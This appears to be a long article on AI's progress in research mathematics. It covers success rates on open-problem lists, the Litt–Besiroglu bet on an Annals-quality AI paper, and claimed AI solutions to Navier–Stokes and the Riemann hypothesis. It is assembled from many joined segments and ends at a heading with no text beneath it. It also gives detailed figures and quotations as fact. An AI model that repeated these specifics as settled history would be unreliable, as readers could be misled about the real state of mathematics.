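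Two of the results were especially important. One showed that the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which govern how evenly the primes are spread, never have a real part above 7/8. Before that, mathematicians could exclude only a thin region that narrows to nothing. Alex Kontorovich said in The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’: Mathematics reels after new OpenAI release* (2026) that a person who did this would get "an instant Fields Medal". AI has since helped to prove the full Riemann hypothesis. The other result showed that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions. Mathematicians had known the same for whole-number solutions since 1970.

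### How many attempts failed

OpenAI disclosed more about its attempts in October than it had in August. It said it had given the model about 4,000 problems, which makes it possible to put the release beside the fixed lists:

| Attempt | Problems | Solved | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaProof Nexus on OEIS conjectures | 492 | 44 | 9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 on OEIS conjectures | 492 | 147 | 30% |
| AlphaProof Nexus on statements of Erdős problems | 353 | 9 | 3% |
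| GPT-6 Astra on FrontierMath Erdős | 68 | 2 | 3% |
| OpenAI's October release, full solutions | About 4,000 | About 234 | 6% |
| OpenAI's October release, all results | About 4,000 | 372 | 9% |

The rates reflect the problems more than the systems. Leech and colleagues note that OpenAI quoted a 45% success rate in an earlier announcement, five times its October rate. AlphaProof Nexus's nine Erdős statements cover only seven numbered problems, and Adamczewski and Bloom count four of those as unambiguously resolved.

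The October figures still leave a lot out. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the computing behind an average result at about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, which Leech and colleagues very roughly convert to $100 to $1,000. That estimate excludes failed attempts. Each full solution took about 17 attempts, so if failures cost as much as successes, the total per solution was roughly $1,700 to $17,000. The result on the zeta function did not come from the standard procedure and probably cost far more. OpenAI also published summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten of the results.

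The best record of failed attempts is for FrontierMath Erdős. Adamczewski and Bloom report that Astra made 172 attempts on 56 problems, two to five for each, and solved none of them. It solved five other problems, two of them on only one of three tries, so a single failure doesn't show that Astra can't solve a problem.

A company can also produce a long list of solutions with a small success rate if it tries enough problems. At 3%, it would need to try about 340 problems to announce ten solutions. But that rate comes from two successes in 68 attempts, which are compatible with a true rate from about 0.4% to 10%, so the company could need as few as 100 attempts or as many as 2,800.

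### Which problems fall first

Most Erdős problems are in number theory, combinatorics and graph theory, where language models have done better than in other fields. Many are also easy to state in Lean. Problems in these areas attracted hobbyists, companies and benchmark designers, so part of AI's apparent strength there comes from the number of attempts.

Early in 2026, neglect was a good predictor of whether AI would solve a problem. Bloom thinks many of the problems that AI solved had been forgotten until his website revived them. Two exceptions are the unit distance conjecture, on which mathematicians had written many papers, and problem 1, which had been open for 95 years.

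Cost gives a rough measure of how hard a problem is for AI. These are Astra's results on the five problems it solved, from all of Adamczewski and Bloom's attempts:

| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 74, on colouring graphs that are almost bipartite | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126, on prime factors of sums | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548, on which graphs must contain every tree of a given size | 1 of 3 | $363 |
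| 1, on sets with distinct sums | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 571, on how many edges a graph can have while avoiding another | 1 of 3 | $617 |

The cost of solving a problem can be far from what a mathematician's estimate of its difficulty would suggest. Bloom had put Problem 74 among the hardest and most interesting on his site, but Astra solved it every time, once for $47. The problem is about graphs, which are networks of points and lines. A graph is bipartite if two colours are enough to give joined points different colours. Erdős and two colleagues suspected that a graph could be as close to bipartite as you like and still need infinitely many colours. Astra used an elementary argument to prove that three colours are enough if the graph is close enough to bipartite.

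People may have missed such solutions because they were trying to prove statements that were false. The unit distance conjecture, the Jacobian conjecture and problems 1 and 74 all turned out to be false. A machine that tries both to prove and to disprove a conjecture has an advantage when experts agree on the wrong answer. But this explains only some of the successes, since Leech and colleagues found that 78 of the 372 October results, or 21%, were counterexamples.

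The need for a Lean proof also affects which problems are solved first on these benchmarks. OpenAI's written disproof of the unit distance conjecture was 18 pages long, but a later formalization required 1.2 million lines of code, mostly because Lean's library lacked a deep theorem that the paper could cite. A model that found the same disproof during FrontierMath Erdős would almost certainly have run out of money before finishing the Lean version and scored zero.

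*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) claims that leading AI systems have become superhuman at finding solutions to open problems. The October release supports this for speed and volume, since no person or department has ever published so many solutions at once. But a list of open problems is a biased test for comparing AI with people, because it leaves out every problem that people have already solved. Mathematicians had, by definition, solved none of Bloom's 68 problems in August, so Astra's 3% doesn't show that it is better than they are. A fairer comparison would give both sides the same amount of time on new problems that neither had tried.

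## A paper fit for the Annals of Mathematics: the Litt and Besiroglu bet

To write a research paper, a mathematician has to decide what is worth proving, explain the result, and persuade referees that it matters. An AI system that works through a list of open conjectures doesn't have to do the first of these. The *Annals of Mathematics*, published at Princeton, is one of the hardest journals to get into. In March 2025, Daniel Litt and Tamay Besiroglu bet on whether AI would be able to write papers of that quality by 2030. Litt conceded in August 2026, although he said AI couldn't do so yet.

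### The terms

On 9 March 2025 Litt posted a thread making fun of predictions that AI would soon be better than people at everything, including smelling flowers. According to Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI’s math skills*, the discussion that followed led to a bet, with Besiroglu staking $250 against Litt's $750. Besiroglu, who had conceded his own bet on slow AI progress in 2023, was now betting on faster progress.

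Besiroglu (2025), in *Will AI be capable of producing an Annals-quality math paper for $100k*, a Manifold market on the same question, set out the terms:

- In March 2030, the best AI models must be capable of writing number theory papers as good as those in the *Annals* in 2025.
- They must do new research autonomously, with no detailed mathematical guidance.
- Each paper may use up to $100,000 of computing.
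- Litt decides whether AI has met the standard.

The bet doesn't require a journal to accept the paper, so slow refereeing can't affect the result. The standard also stays at its 2025 level, even if AI makes theorems so easy to produce that editors become harder to impress. Litt said $100,000 was a rough estimate of what it costs to have a top mathematician produce one such paper.

Traders asked whether a single paper would be enough. Besiroglu answered by posting ChatGPT's reading of the terms. Litt then said that the bet was about a capability, so AI would have to be able to produce such papers repeatedly, though an autonomous proof of the Riemann hypothesis would probably be enough by itself. In Epoch AI's January 2026 interview, *Daniel Litt*, he added that finding "one weird example" that refutes a major conjecture would not count. This mattered within months, because AI's results on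 unit distances and the Jacobian conjecture were both counterexamples.

Another trader asked whether the $100,000 had to cover failed attempts. The reply, apparently from Litt, was that the limit applied to the expected cost of getting a qualifying paper, which is c/r if an attempt costs c dollars and succeeds with probability r. At $2,000 an attempt, AI could fail 49 times out of 50 and stay within the limit. OpenAI's August results cost about $2,000 or less each, not counting failures, and GPT-6 Astra's five solutions to hard Erdős problems cost about $44,000 each, counting failures. Getting a paper into the *Annals* is harder than solving most of those problems, but the budget doesn't look like the main obstacle.

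Litt had money at stake in the bet he was judging. He said he would lean towards Besiroglu if the outcome was unclear, for example if AI wrote great papers in some parts of number theory but not in others.

### Three-to-one odds and a 63% price

At three-to-one odds, both sides break even on average if Besiroglu has a 25% chance of winning. If his chance is p, his expected gain in dollars is 750p − 250(1 − p) = 1,000p − 250, and Litt's is the negative of that.

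Traders on Besiroglu's market were much more confident than Litt had been:

| Date | Price | Traders | Volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 63% | 190 | Ṁ250,000 |
| December 2025 | 56% | 197 | Ṁ280,000 |
| April 2026 | 63% | 293 | Ṁ510,000 |

Someone who believed the 63% would have expected to make 1,000 × 0.63 − 250 = $380 by staking $250 on Besiroglu's side. But the comparison is a little unfair to Litt. By October the traders had seven more months of evidence, including the olympiad golds. They were also predicting how Litt would rule, and he had promised to lean towards Besiroglu in unclear cases.

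All three prices predate the concession. Between the last two, Litt wrote that he expected to lose, and the price rose by only seven points, back to its October level. Traders may have learned little from his statement, since "expect to lose" means only that the chance of losing is above 50%, and they already thought so.

One sceptical trader put the chance in single digits, because models kept making serious mistakes and would have to write at least 25 pages of unusual argument without one. If each page has an independent 5% chance of a fatal error, a 25-page proof has a 0.95²⁵, or 28%, chance of being correct. With a 1% chance of error per page, that rises to 78%. The trader wondered whether integration with Lean might help, and it has, because a model that can check its own proof can also repair it.

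A different trader thought that a YES would mean the world was already changing beyond recognition. The *Annals* publishes around 40 papers a year, so at $100,000 each, AI could match its annual output for $4 million. For $400 million it could produce 100 times as much, which the trader guessed would be worth more than everything mathematicians do in a year. This assumes that the 4,000th paper would cost no more than the first, but a system that is brilliant at one kind of problem may run out of such problems long before it has written 4,000 papers.

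### How Litt changed his mind

When he made the bet, Litt thought it quite likely that AI would be involved in an *Annals* paper by 2030, but quite unlikely that it would produce one on its own by then. He expected models to do high-quality research within the next couple of decades.

The olympiad golds of July 2025 did not persuade Litt that this was close. In a post that Willison (2025) reproduces, he pointed out that contestants spend an average of 90 minutes on each problem, whereas good research takes months or years. He suspected that AI was held back by the same problems that kept it from doing many other jobs. These included difficulty with long context, long-term planning and consistency, as well as unclear rewards and a lack of training data. He acknowledged that some of these problems might already have been solved.

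In the January interview Litt still said that models couldn't do any task that takes a person six months. He was watching for signs such as an interesting new definition, a good question or conjecture, a new technique, or some kind of theory building, and he didn't think he had seen any of them. His original 25% now felt "a little bit low", but he would raise it only a little.

A month later he expected to lose the bet. Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* quotes his February essay, where he says that his timelines had shifted slowly over the past year and that he was writing because he had misjudged the models that already existed. Forecasters who underestimate existing models will predict milestones too late even if they are right about the speed of progress.

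On 1 August OpenAI announced ten results on open problems. Litt called them "a big deal", according to the blogger Zvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, and conceded the bet within about a week. None of the ten was mainly about number theory, so they could not have met the bet's terms directly, but they changed his forecast. He told Be Giant that the event "still has not happened" but that he expected it very soon.

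### Missing skills that turned out not to matter

Litt had expected slower progress, and he gave two other explanations for his error. One was that he had misjudged which skills models needed for research. By 2025 they seemed to know the entire literature, and a person who knew that much would almost certainly have done very good mathematics. The models weren't doing so, and Litt concluded that they lacked some necessary abilities. They then acquired some of these faster than he expected, and they didn't need others because they were so far above human level in other areas.

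The unit distance disproof is a good example. Jacob Tsimerman had briefly tried to find a counterexample himself, using number fields, which are number systems that extend the fractions. He kept their degree, a measure of their size, within a fixed limit. He had thought of letting the degree grow, but such constructions are hard to keep track of and often fail. OpenAI's model successfully used this approach. A mathematician has to judge which approaches deserve months of effort. A model that can try very many approaches, and can draw on the relevant theory in every field, can succeed with poorer judgement.

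In September, a month after the concession, Li and Litt (2026) discussed in *Daniel Litt* what models still did badly, including intuition, theory building and identifying the right questions. These weaknesses overlap heavily with the signs Litt had been waiting for in January. AI therefore came close enough to the *Annals* standard for him to pay the bet while it was still weak at several of the things he had thought it would need. Anyone relying on those signs would have had very little warning.

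### One Annals paper is not any Annals paper

Litt's other explanation was that he had imagined that a model able to produce one *Annals* paper could produce any of them. "That is definitely not true," he said in August. He thought AI's best work covered a fairly small part of what mathematicians do.

No mathematician can write every kind of *Annals* paper either. Litt has published one there, and even the mathematicians he knows who publish about one a year aren't better than him in every area. It was still reasonable to expect more generality from AI, because a model can be trained on far more mathematics than anyone has time to learn.

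The bet was meant as a proxy for whether AI would have an absolute advantage over top mathematicians in research, but by January Litt considered it "a very poor proxy". In the notation used earlier to compare AI with mathematicians, the bet only requires a(t) to be high enough on a reasonable supply of number theory problems t, while an absolute advantage would require a(t) to be high on nearly all of them.

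An idea from Timothy Gowers and his group at Cambridge may help explain which papers AI will produce first. They measure a proof's difficulty by the shortest set of hints that would let an expert reconstruct it. Hints can be measured in bits, as with integer sequences. If experts give a conjecture only a 5% chance of being false, the hint "look for a counterexample" is worth log₂(1/0.05), or about 4.3 bits. A solver who lacks k bits of hints can still try every possibility, but there are 2^k of them.

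Suppose, for illustration, that trying one set of hints costs $10. The bet's $100,000 then buys 10,000 tries, enough to cover all 8,192 possibilities for 13 bits of hints. Doubling the budget adds only one bit, so a proof that needs 30 bits would cost more than $10 billion. Real systems search more efficiently, but the calculation shows how AI could write some *Annals* papers cheaply and still be far from able to write others.

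Gowers guessed that the unit distance disproof needed a fairly short set of hints. He thought Larry Guth and Nets Katz's proof about distinct distances, which the *Annals* published in 2015, would need quite a bit more. He said in May that he did not expect AI to plateau at the easier kind of proof.

### Why a concession is not a resolution

If the bet eventually resolves YES, the forecasts would get these Brier scores, where lower is better:

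| Forecast | Score if YES | Score if NO |
|---|---|---|
| Litt's odds, March 2025 (25%) | 0.56 | 0.06 |
| Manifold, October 2025 and April 2026 (63%) | 0.14 | 0.40 |
| Manifold, December 2025 (56%) | 0.19 | 0.31 |

Litt's real probability in 2025 may have been lower than 25%, which would give him a worse score if the answer is YES. The 63% forecast has the better expected score whenever the true chance is above 44%, the midpoint between 25% and 63%.

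It is too early to enter the YES scores, because Litt conceded on the basis of a forecast that could be wrong. Conceding cost him $750. If he thought Besiroglu had probability p of winning, waiting would have cost him 1,000p − 250 dollars on average, so he gave up 1,000(1 − p) dollars in expected value. That is $50 if p was 95%, and $100 if it was 90%. Plenty of people would pay that much to settle the matter and be seen to change their mind promptly. The concession is good evidence that Litt's probability was high, but he didn't have to be certain.

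The case for YES has strengthened since August. OpenAI's October release included two major results in number theory, though the one on the zeta function may have cost more than the budget allows. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Zvi, 2026) reports that Claude and Anthropic's Levent Alpöge proved the hypothesis in November and that the Lean community verified the proof.

Litt had said that such a proof should settle the market, provided AI found it autonomously. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that this proof, unlike other recent AI results, seems to have required the expertise of the person guiding the model. It also reports that experts could not understand Alpöge's outline of the argument. Lean has checked the proof, so its correctness isn't in doubt, but the bet is about papers, and an *Annals* paper has to be readable. Litt could still reasonably rule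 for YES, especially as he promised to favour Besiroglu in unclear cases. That ruling would resolve the question, which his August concession did not.

### Getting into the journal

At least two leading mathematicians think AI has already produced a result good enough for the *Annals*. Gowers said of the unit distance disproof that if a person had submitted it to the *Annals* and the editors had asked for his quick opinion, he would have recommended acceptance without hesitation. Tsimerman said he would accept it for any journal.

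However, *Annals of Mathematics* is not known to have accepted any AI-written paper. On 4 December 2026, its *Articles To appear in forthcoming issues* page listed 27 accepted papers. All the named authors were people, and none of the papers presented a known AI result. This is weak evidence about what AI can do, because publication is slow. One of the 27 is Peter Keevash's "The existence of designs", which he first circulated in 2014. A paper that AI wrote in May 2026 would have needed an exceptionally quick review to be on the list by December.

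Other journals have accepted work in which AI played a large part. Backlist's *AxiomProver-generated math papers accepted by peer-reviewed journals* mentions five papers, in algebraic geometry, representation theory, number theory and combinatorics. It calls the papers AI-assisted and the journals "solid", so they are a much weaker milestone than an autonomous paper in the *Annals*.

The *Annals*' *Submission Guidelines* also require authors to be human and to take full responsibility for the paper, including its citations. Authors must declare any use of AI, and if AI contributed an idea or a proof, they should describe it and say where it appears. These rules don't exclude a proof found entirely by AI, but a human author has to be willing to take responsibility for it. OpenAI has put only the company's name on its results since August, and Anthropic has listed Claude as an author, so neither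 company could submit those papers without changing the byline.

This makes an older Metaculus question about *Annals* articles, *When will a computer program be listed as an author*, almost useless as a measure of ability. In January 2025, 29 forecasters had a median of May 2030, with a 25% chance that it would happen before July 2025 and a 25% chance that it would happen after February 2037. A 25% chance within about six months was far too high, because the journal often takes longer than that to review a paper.

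The Metaculus median is only two months after the deadline of Litt's bet, but the two questions could easily have opposite answers. Even if AI wrote many *Annals* papers, the Metaculus question would stay open under the journal's present rules. If the editors dropped the rule, an ordinary program could resolve the question by being listed as a co-author. For decades, the mathematician Doron Zeilberger has listed his computer as a co-author, under the name Shalosh B. Ekhad, on papers in other journals.

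The rule would be hard to change while mathematicians hold their current views on credit. Thousands of them have signed the Leiden Declaration, published in June 2026, which holds that credit and responsibility for a result belong to people. A language model can fill only some of an author's roles. David Holmes, who helped write the declaration, told Quanta Magazine that these roles include having the idea, writing the text, answering questions and being embarrassed by mistakes.

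With the required declarations, forecasters could better ask when the *Annals* will publish a paper whose human authors credit AI with the main proof. Anyone could check the answer, and it wouldn't depend on whether a program may be listed as an author. It would still depend on how long the referees take and whether authors are honest. About half of new mathematics papers now disclose some contribution from AI, but Johannes Schmitt, who also helped write the declaration, says that some people use AI without admitting it.

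## The Millennium Prize Problems

The Millennium Prize Problems are seven fixed questions, whereas a paper for the *Annals* can be about anything worth proving. The Clay Mathematics Institute, a private foundation, announced the problems in May 2000 and offered $1 million for a solution to each. Most forecasts put the first AI solution in the 2030s, but AI systems solved two of the problems in the autumn of 2026, with very different amounts of human help.

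| Problem | What it asks |
|---|---|
| Poincaré conjecture | If every loop in a finite three-dimensional space without edges can shrink to a point, is the space a three-dimensional sphere? |
| Navier–Stokes | Does a smooth three-dimensional fluid flow stay smooth forever, or can it break down? |
| Riemann hypothesis | Do all the nontrivial zeros of the Riemann zeta function have real part 1/2? |
| P versus NP | If a computer can check solutions to a problem quickly, can it always find one quickly? |
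| Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture | Does the behaviour of a certain function at one point show how many independent solutions in fractions an elliptic curve (a kind of cubic equation) has? |
| Hodge conjecture | Do certain topological features of shapes defined by polynomials always come from smaller shapes that polynomials also define? |
| Yang–Mills | Can mathematicians rigorously construct a quantum theory of the kind used for particle forces, and prove that its lightest particle has positive mass? |

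MathWorld's *Millennium Prize Problems* gives the exact problem statements. Grigori Perelman proved the Poincaré conjecture in preprints from 2002 and 2003, and nobody solved another of the problems for more than 20 years.

This record is one reason forecasters treated the problems as the hardest milestones. The Clay Mathematics Institute also chose them to be hard, and one of its stated aims was to emphasize the importance of tackling such problems, according to its *Millennium Prize Problems Lecture Series*. The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, had a special reputation. The number theorist Andrew Sutherland said in 2024 that an AI able to prove it was "not one I'd want to meet", according to Scientific American's *The million-dollar math problem hardly anyone is trying to solve*. Terence Tao gave a mathematical reason for this reputation in March 2026, saying that mathematicians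 were fairly sure a proof would need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant fields (quoted in Williams (2026), *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*).

### What forecasters expected

Forecasting questions about these problems differ in what they require. Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) requires an AI system to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof. *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (isinlor, 2020) asks only about the next problem to be solved. On Manifold, a play-money site, *Will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem before 2030?* requires an autonomous proof, while *Will at least one of the remaining Millenium Problems be solved* accepts a proof by anyone if Clay recognizes it. Manifold's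 *Will a Human or AI model solve the Riemann hypothesis by 2028?* distinguishes between solutions by people and by machines.

| Date of forecast | Site | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Metaculus | Independent AI solution, published in a journal | Median December 2033; 39% before 2030 |
| April 2025 | Manifold | Any solution before 2030, recognized by Clay | 47% |
| July 2025 | Metaculus | Independent AI solution, published in a journal | Median July 2036; 28% before 2030 |
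| July 2025 | Manifold | Autonomous AI solution before 2030 | 31% |
| November 2025 | Metaculus | AI solves the next problem | 38% |
| November 2025 | Metaculus | Anyone proves or disproves the Riemann hypothesis | Median December 2059 |
| February 2026 | Manifold | Riemann hypothesis by 2028 | No proof 75%; people with AI 20%; AI 3%; people alone 1.7% |
| June 2026 | Metaculus | Independent AI solution, published in a journal | Median December 2035; 26.5% before 2030 |

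Between January 2025 and June 2026, AI won olympiad gold and disproved the unit distance conjecture, yet the median Metaculus forecast for when AI would independently solve a Millennium Prize Problem became two years later. The forecast chance of success before 2030 fell from 39% to 26.5%, partly because less time was left. If the chance were the same every year, 39% over five years would become about 30% over the remaining three and a half, so the forecasters did not raise their estimate of the yearly chance despite a year and a half of rapid progress. No more than about 20 people contributed forecasts, and some may not have revisited the question.

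On Metaculus' *Will another Millennium Prize Problem be solved before 2028?*, which had closed by January 2025, 182 forecasters gave a 58% chance of a solution by anyone. In November 2025, 61 forecasters on a similar Metaculus question gave a 25% chance of one before October 2028.

### Navier–Stokes, with and without a push

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how the velocity u of a fluid changes. For an incompressible fluid of density 1 they are

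∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = ν∆u − ∇p + f, with ∇·u = 0.

Here p is the pressure, ν the viscosity (the fluid's internal friction) and f an outside force, such as stirring. Engineers compute approximate solutions to the equations every day. The Millennium problem is whether a flow that starts smooth can develop a singularity, or "blow up", for example by reaching infinite speed in a finite time. Under Clay's official statement, a solver can prove either that unforced flows always stay smooth or that a flow can break down. A breakdown caused by an outside force also counts, as long as the force is smooth.

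OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), released on 8 September, presents a proof that flows can break down under a smooth, nonzero force. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026), OpenAI's mathematicians directed 10,000 AI agents running an unreleased model. The agents took about 88 hours, and GPT-6 Astra spent another 17 hours writing and checking a version in Lean.

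*On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) summarizes a complaint by Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who had also been working on the problem. He and Anthropic's Levent Alpöge had spent almost a year on it, using both Claude and OpenAI's Codex, and made a breakthrough on 15 August. They had results on blowup with a smooth force for three related sets of equations. *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium* (Tao, 2026) called these results exciting. OpenAI began its own effort after hearing rumours on 1 September that two Millennium problems had been resolved. Buckmaster says OpenAI eventually agreed that it had sent its first prompt after information about his work reached the company. He also asked whether the model had been trained on his Codex sessions, which held all his drafts, and says he got no answer. *OpenAI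 claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* (Howlett) reports that OpenAI denied all the allegations.

The September proof left open whether a fluid can break down without an outside force. On 20 November, Buckmaster and Alpöge proved that it can. Their proof made heavy use of AI and has a Lean version. The theorem is stronger because Clay's rules allow a force but don't require one. Tao (2026) says in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that they followed one of the expected routes. They used a computer to build an approximate flow that repeats itself at smaller and smaller scales, then proved that an exact solution lies nearby.

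Such a flow can blow up because of how the equations scale. If an unforced flow satisfies them, so does a copy that is half the size, moves twice as fast and takes a quarter of the time. Suppose a flow turns into such a copy of itself after one second. That copy would turn into a still smaller one after another quarter of a second, and the next would do so after a sixteenth. Since 1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + … = 4/3, the speed would double infinitely many times within 4/3 seconds.

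### What the Riemann hypothesis says

Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on the same day. The zeta function is ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + …, which mathematicians extend to complex values of s where the sum doesn't converge. Its zeros at −2, −4, −6, … are called the trivial zeros. The hypothesis is that every other zero has real part 1/2.

These zeros control how evenly the primes are spread. Near a large number x, about one number in ln x is prime. Adding up these chances gives an estimate of the number of primes up to n, and the hypothesis implies that the estimate is never wrong by much more than √n. For n = 10¹², the estimate is 37,607,950,281 and the true count is 37,607,912,018. The difference is 38,263, well below √n, which is one million.

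OpenAI's October result is that no zero of the zeta function has a real part above 7/8. This limits the error in estimating the number of primes up to n only to roughly n^(7/8). For n = 10¹², that is about 32 billion, nearly as large as the number of primes being estimated. The bound becomes useful only for much larger n, although Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, notes that the result has most of the full hypothesis's implications for number theory.

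Alpöge also proved the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions. Mathematicians use these relatives of the zeta function to study primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15, where every number leaves remainder 3 when divided by 4.

### What Alpöge did and what Claude did

Alpöge's note, quoted at length by Zvi, gives a 41-day timeline, from OpenAI's release on 6 October to the generalized hypothesis on 16 November. The starting point was a version of the hypothesis that mathematicians had proved long before, with polynomials in place of whole numbers. Sergei Stepanov had found a particularly simple proof of it. His proof depends on multiplicity, the number of times a root repeats, which you can detect by differentiating. Whole numbers can't be differentiated, so the proof doesn't carry over directly.

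Alpöge says he had Claude work with him on combining two ideas from a simplified setting, and that he guided the work to the corresponding situation for the real problem. He says Claude then "far outpaced" him. To imitate multiplicity, Claude proposed a chain of theta lifts, which are operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. For a sum over numbers up to X, the chain had √X links, or 1,000 when X is a million. Alpöge expected this detail alone to astonish other mathematicians.

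According to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), the claimed proof was released only as Lean code because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. The code has about 17 million lines in 175,187 files.

### How outsiders checked 17 million lines

Eight days before the release, Kevin Buzzard had published four questions to ask about any AI-written Lean proof, so the standard was set before anyone knew which result it would apply to. On 21 November, the Lean community blog certified that the proof met this standard. Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, ran a separate check. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) documents that check with logs and with scripts that anyone can rerun.

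| What could have gone wrong | How the checkers ruled it out |
|---|---|
| The code proves a different statement | Lean's mathematical library already contained the hypothesis, and two independent tools matched the proved theorem to it |
| The proof assumes something extra | Rubinstein found that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms |
| A bug in Lean's kernel lets a false step through | Several independently written checkers accepted the proof; one of them, nanoda, went through 1,484,729 declarations |
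| Lean's underlying logic is unsound | Two of the checkers have their own formal proofs of reliability: if standard set theory is sound, neither can accept a false proof |
| Malicious code interferes with the checker | The checkers worked on an exported copy that could not run any code |

Aaronson pointed out on the day of the release that bugs in Lean's kernel had once allowed proofs that 0 = 1. He still bet on the proof, partly because nobody had yet needed to retract an AI result with a Lean certificate.

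A 940-page proof of the same hypothesis, written by Alessandro Masullo without AI, appeared on the same day and shows how unusual this speed was. One mathematician had been reading it for months. Torres notes that readers using AI models reported problems in it within about eight hours of its publication.

### No pathway in August

In August 2026, Anthropic asked an unreleased version of Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis. Claude soon gave up on the hypothesis and worked on a related question. Mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6% of the nontrivial zeros have real part 1/2, and Claude raised this lower bound to 67.2%. It tried 650 ideas that failed and used 60 subordinate agents to check its approaches, while the staff mostly offered encouragement.

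Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* reported that the hypothesis was no closer to a solution than a week earlier. James Maynard, an Oxford mathematician, saw "no pathway" from any of these approaches to the hypothesis. Even 100% would not have been enough, because 100% of an infinite set can still leave exceptions. For example, the share of whole numbers up to n that are perfect squares shrinks to zero as n grows, so 100% of whole numbers are non-squares, yet there are infinitely many squares.

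Maynard may well have been right about the method, since the November proof derives from Stepanov's argument instead. But his judgement was little guide to how soon AI would find another method. The proof came about three months later, so a forecaster who took his judgement as evidence that a proof was far away would have been wrong.

Other forecasts from the last weeks were no better. In October Tao speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. Williams reports that superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate predictions, gave a 10% chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of the year. At a dinner on 19 November, somebody asked Aaronson whether an AI proof was still several years away. He cited the October result and answered that people shouldn't be sure of such things any more, then woke up to the news the next morning. At least one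 commenter on his blog had bet a penny that the hypothesis would be resolved by the end of 2027.

### Which "Riemann at 2035"?

Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote after the announcement that forecasters "still had Riemann at 2035 one week earlier". He didn't name the question, but two Metaculus questions fit the date. One, about an independent AI solution, had a median of December 2035 in June, but it covers all the open Millennium problems and requires a journal to publish the proof.

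The other question is when the Riemann hypothesis will be resolved, by anyone. *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (Häggström, 2026) links to it and reports that its central estimate was 2035 only days before the proof. Yudkowsky almost certainly meant this question, so his figure was not a forecast about AI in particular. Since an AI proof is only one way to resolve the hypothesis, the same forecasters' date for AI should have been 2035 or later.

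Metaculus forecasters had put their estimate in the 2040s as recently as July, so they had noticed the summer's progress. Zvi adds that many of them don't keep their forecasts up to date, and that the real expectation was probably somewhat earlier than 2035, though still much later than 2026.

If the chance per year is constant, a median nine years away implies a chance of about 0.8% in any 40 days. Claude did worse than this estimate, giving a 0.05% chance of a proof in a 40-day window and calling anything above 0.5% "badly miscalibrated". It later recognized that its biggest mistake was ignoring the hint in the question that a proof might already exist.

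### Which forecasts have come true

Three narrower Manifold markets help show how much the wording matters. *Will an AI System Solve One of the Remaining Millennium Prize Problems* had a deadline of June 2025. *OpenAI discovers the first proof of the Riemann Hypothesis before 2027?* was limited to one company, and *Which Millenium Problems will be among the last 3 to be solved?* concerned only the order of solution. In the table, "in substance" means the events settle the question, whether or not a judge has ruled.

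| Question | Forecast | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI solves one by June 2025 | | Resolved NO |
| OpenAI is first to prove the Riemann hypothesis | 3% (April 2026) | NO in substance |
| The Riemann hypothesis is among the last three solved | 58% (February 2026) | NO in substance, since four others are open |
| Anyone solves another by the end of 2026 | 10% (autumn 2026) | YES in substance |
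| AI solves the next one | 38% (November 2025) | Probably YES, through Navier–Stokes |
| Autonomous AI solution before 2030 | 31% (July 2025) | Not yet |
| Independent AI solution, published in a journal | Median December 2035 (June 2026) | Not yet |
| Any solution before 2030, recognized by Clay | 47% (April 2025) | Not yet |
| Who proves the Riemann hypothesis by 2028 | 20% for people with AI (February 2026) | Not yet, for want of a journal paper |

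Most of the open questions await Clay's formal review. Clay considers a solution only after a qualifying outlet has published it, at least two years have passed since publication, and mathematicians generally accept it. For Clay to recognize a solution before 2030, the paper has to appear by the end of 2027, even if Clay decides as soon as the two years are up. Perelman's preprints came out in 2002 and 2003, and Clay announced his prize in 2010. So far Clay has described Navier–Stokes as "apparently" settled and has awarded no prize for either problem.

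Whether Claude worked autonomously is harder to settle. Under the rules of Manifold's 31% market, people may design, train and prompt a model, but "no new mathematical insights may be added by people". By Alpöge's account, he chose the setting in which Claude made its advances, so the proof of the Riemann hypothesis seems to fail this test. The proof fits the "people with AI" option in the February market much better.

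OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof is a stronger candidate. OpenAI's staff picked the problem and directed the agents, which the rules appear to allow. But the rules limit people to curating publicly available training data, so if the model had learned from Buckmaster's private drafts, a strict judge could rule NO. The rumours also helped, even if they contained no mathematics, because believing that somebody has just solved a problem is a good reason to spend a lot of computing on it.

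The Metaculus wording, "operating independently", gives the judge more freedom. There would be little doubt about how to resolve either question if it covered only when a computer-checked AI proof would exist, and a separate question covered who gets credit.

### A proof that nobody can yet explain

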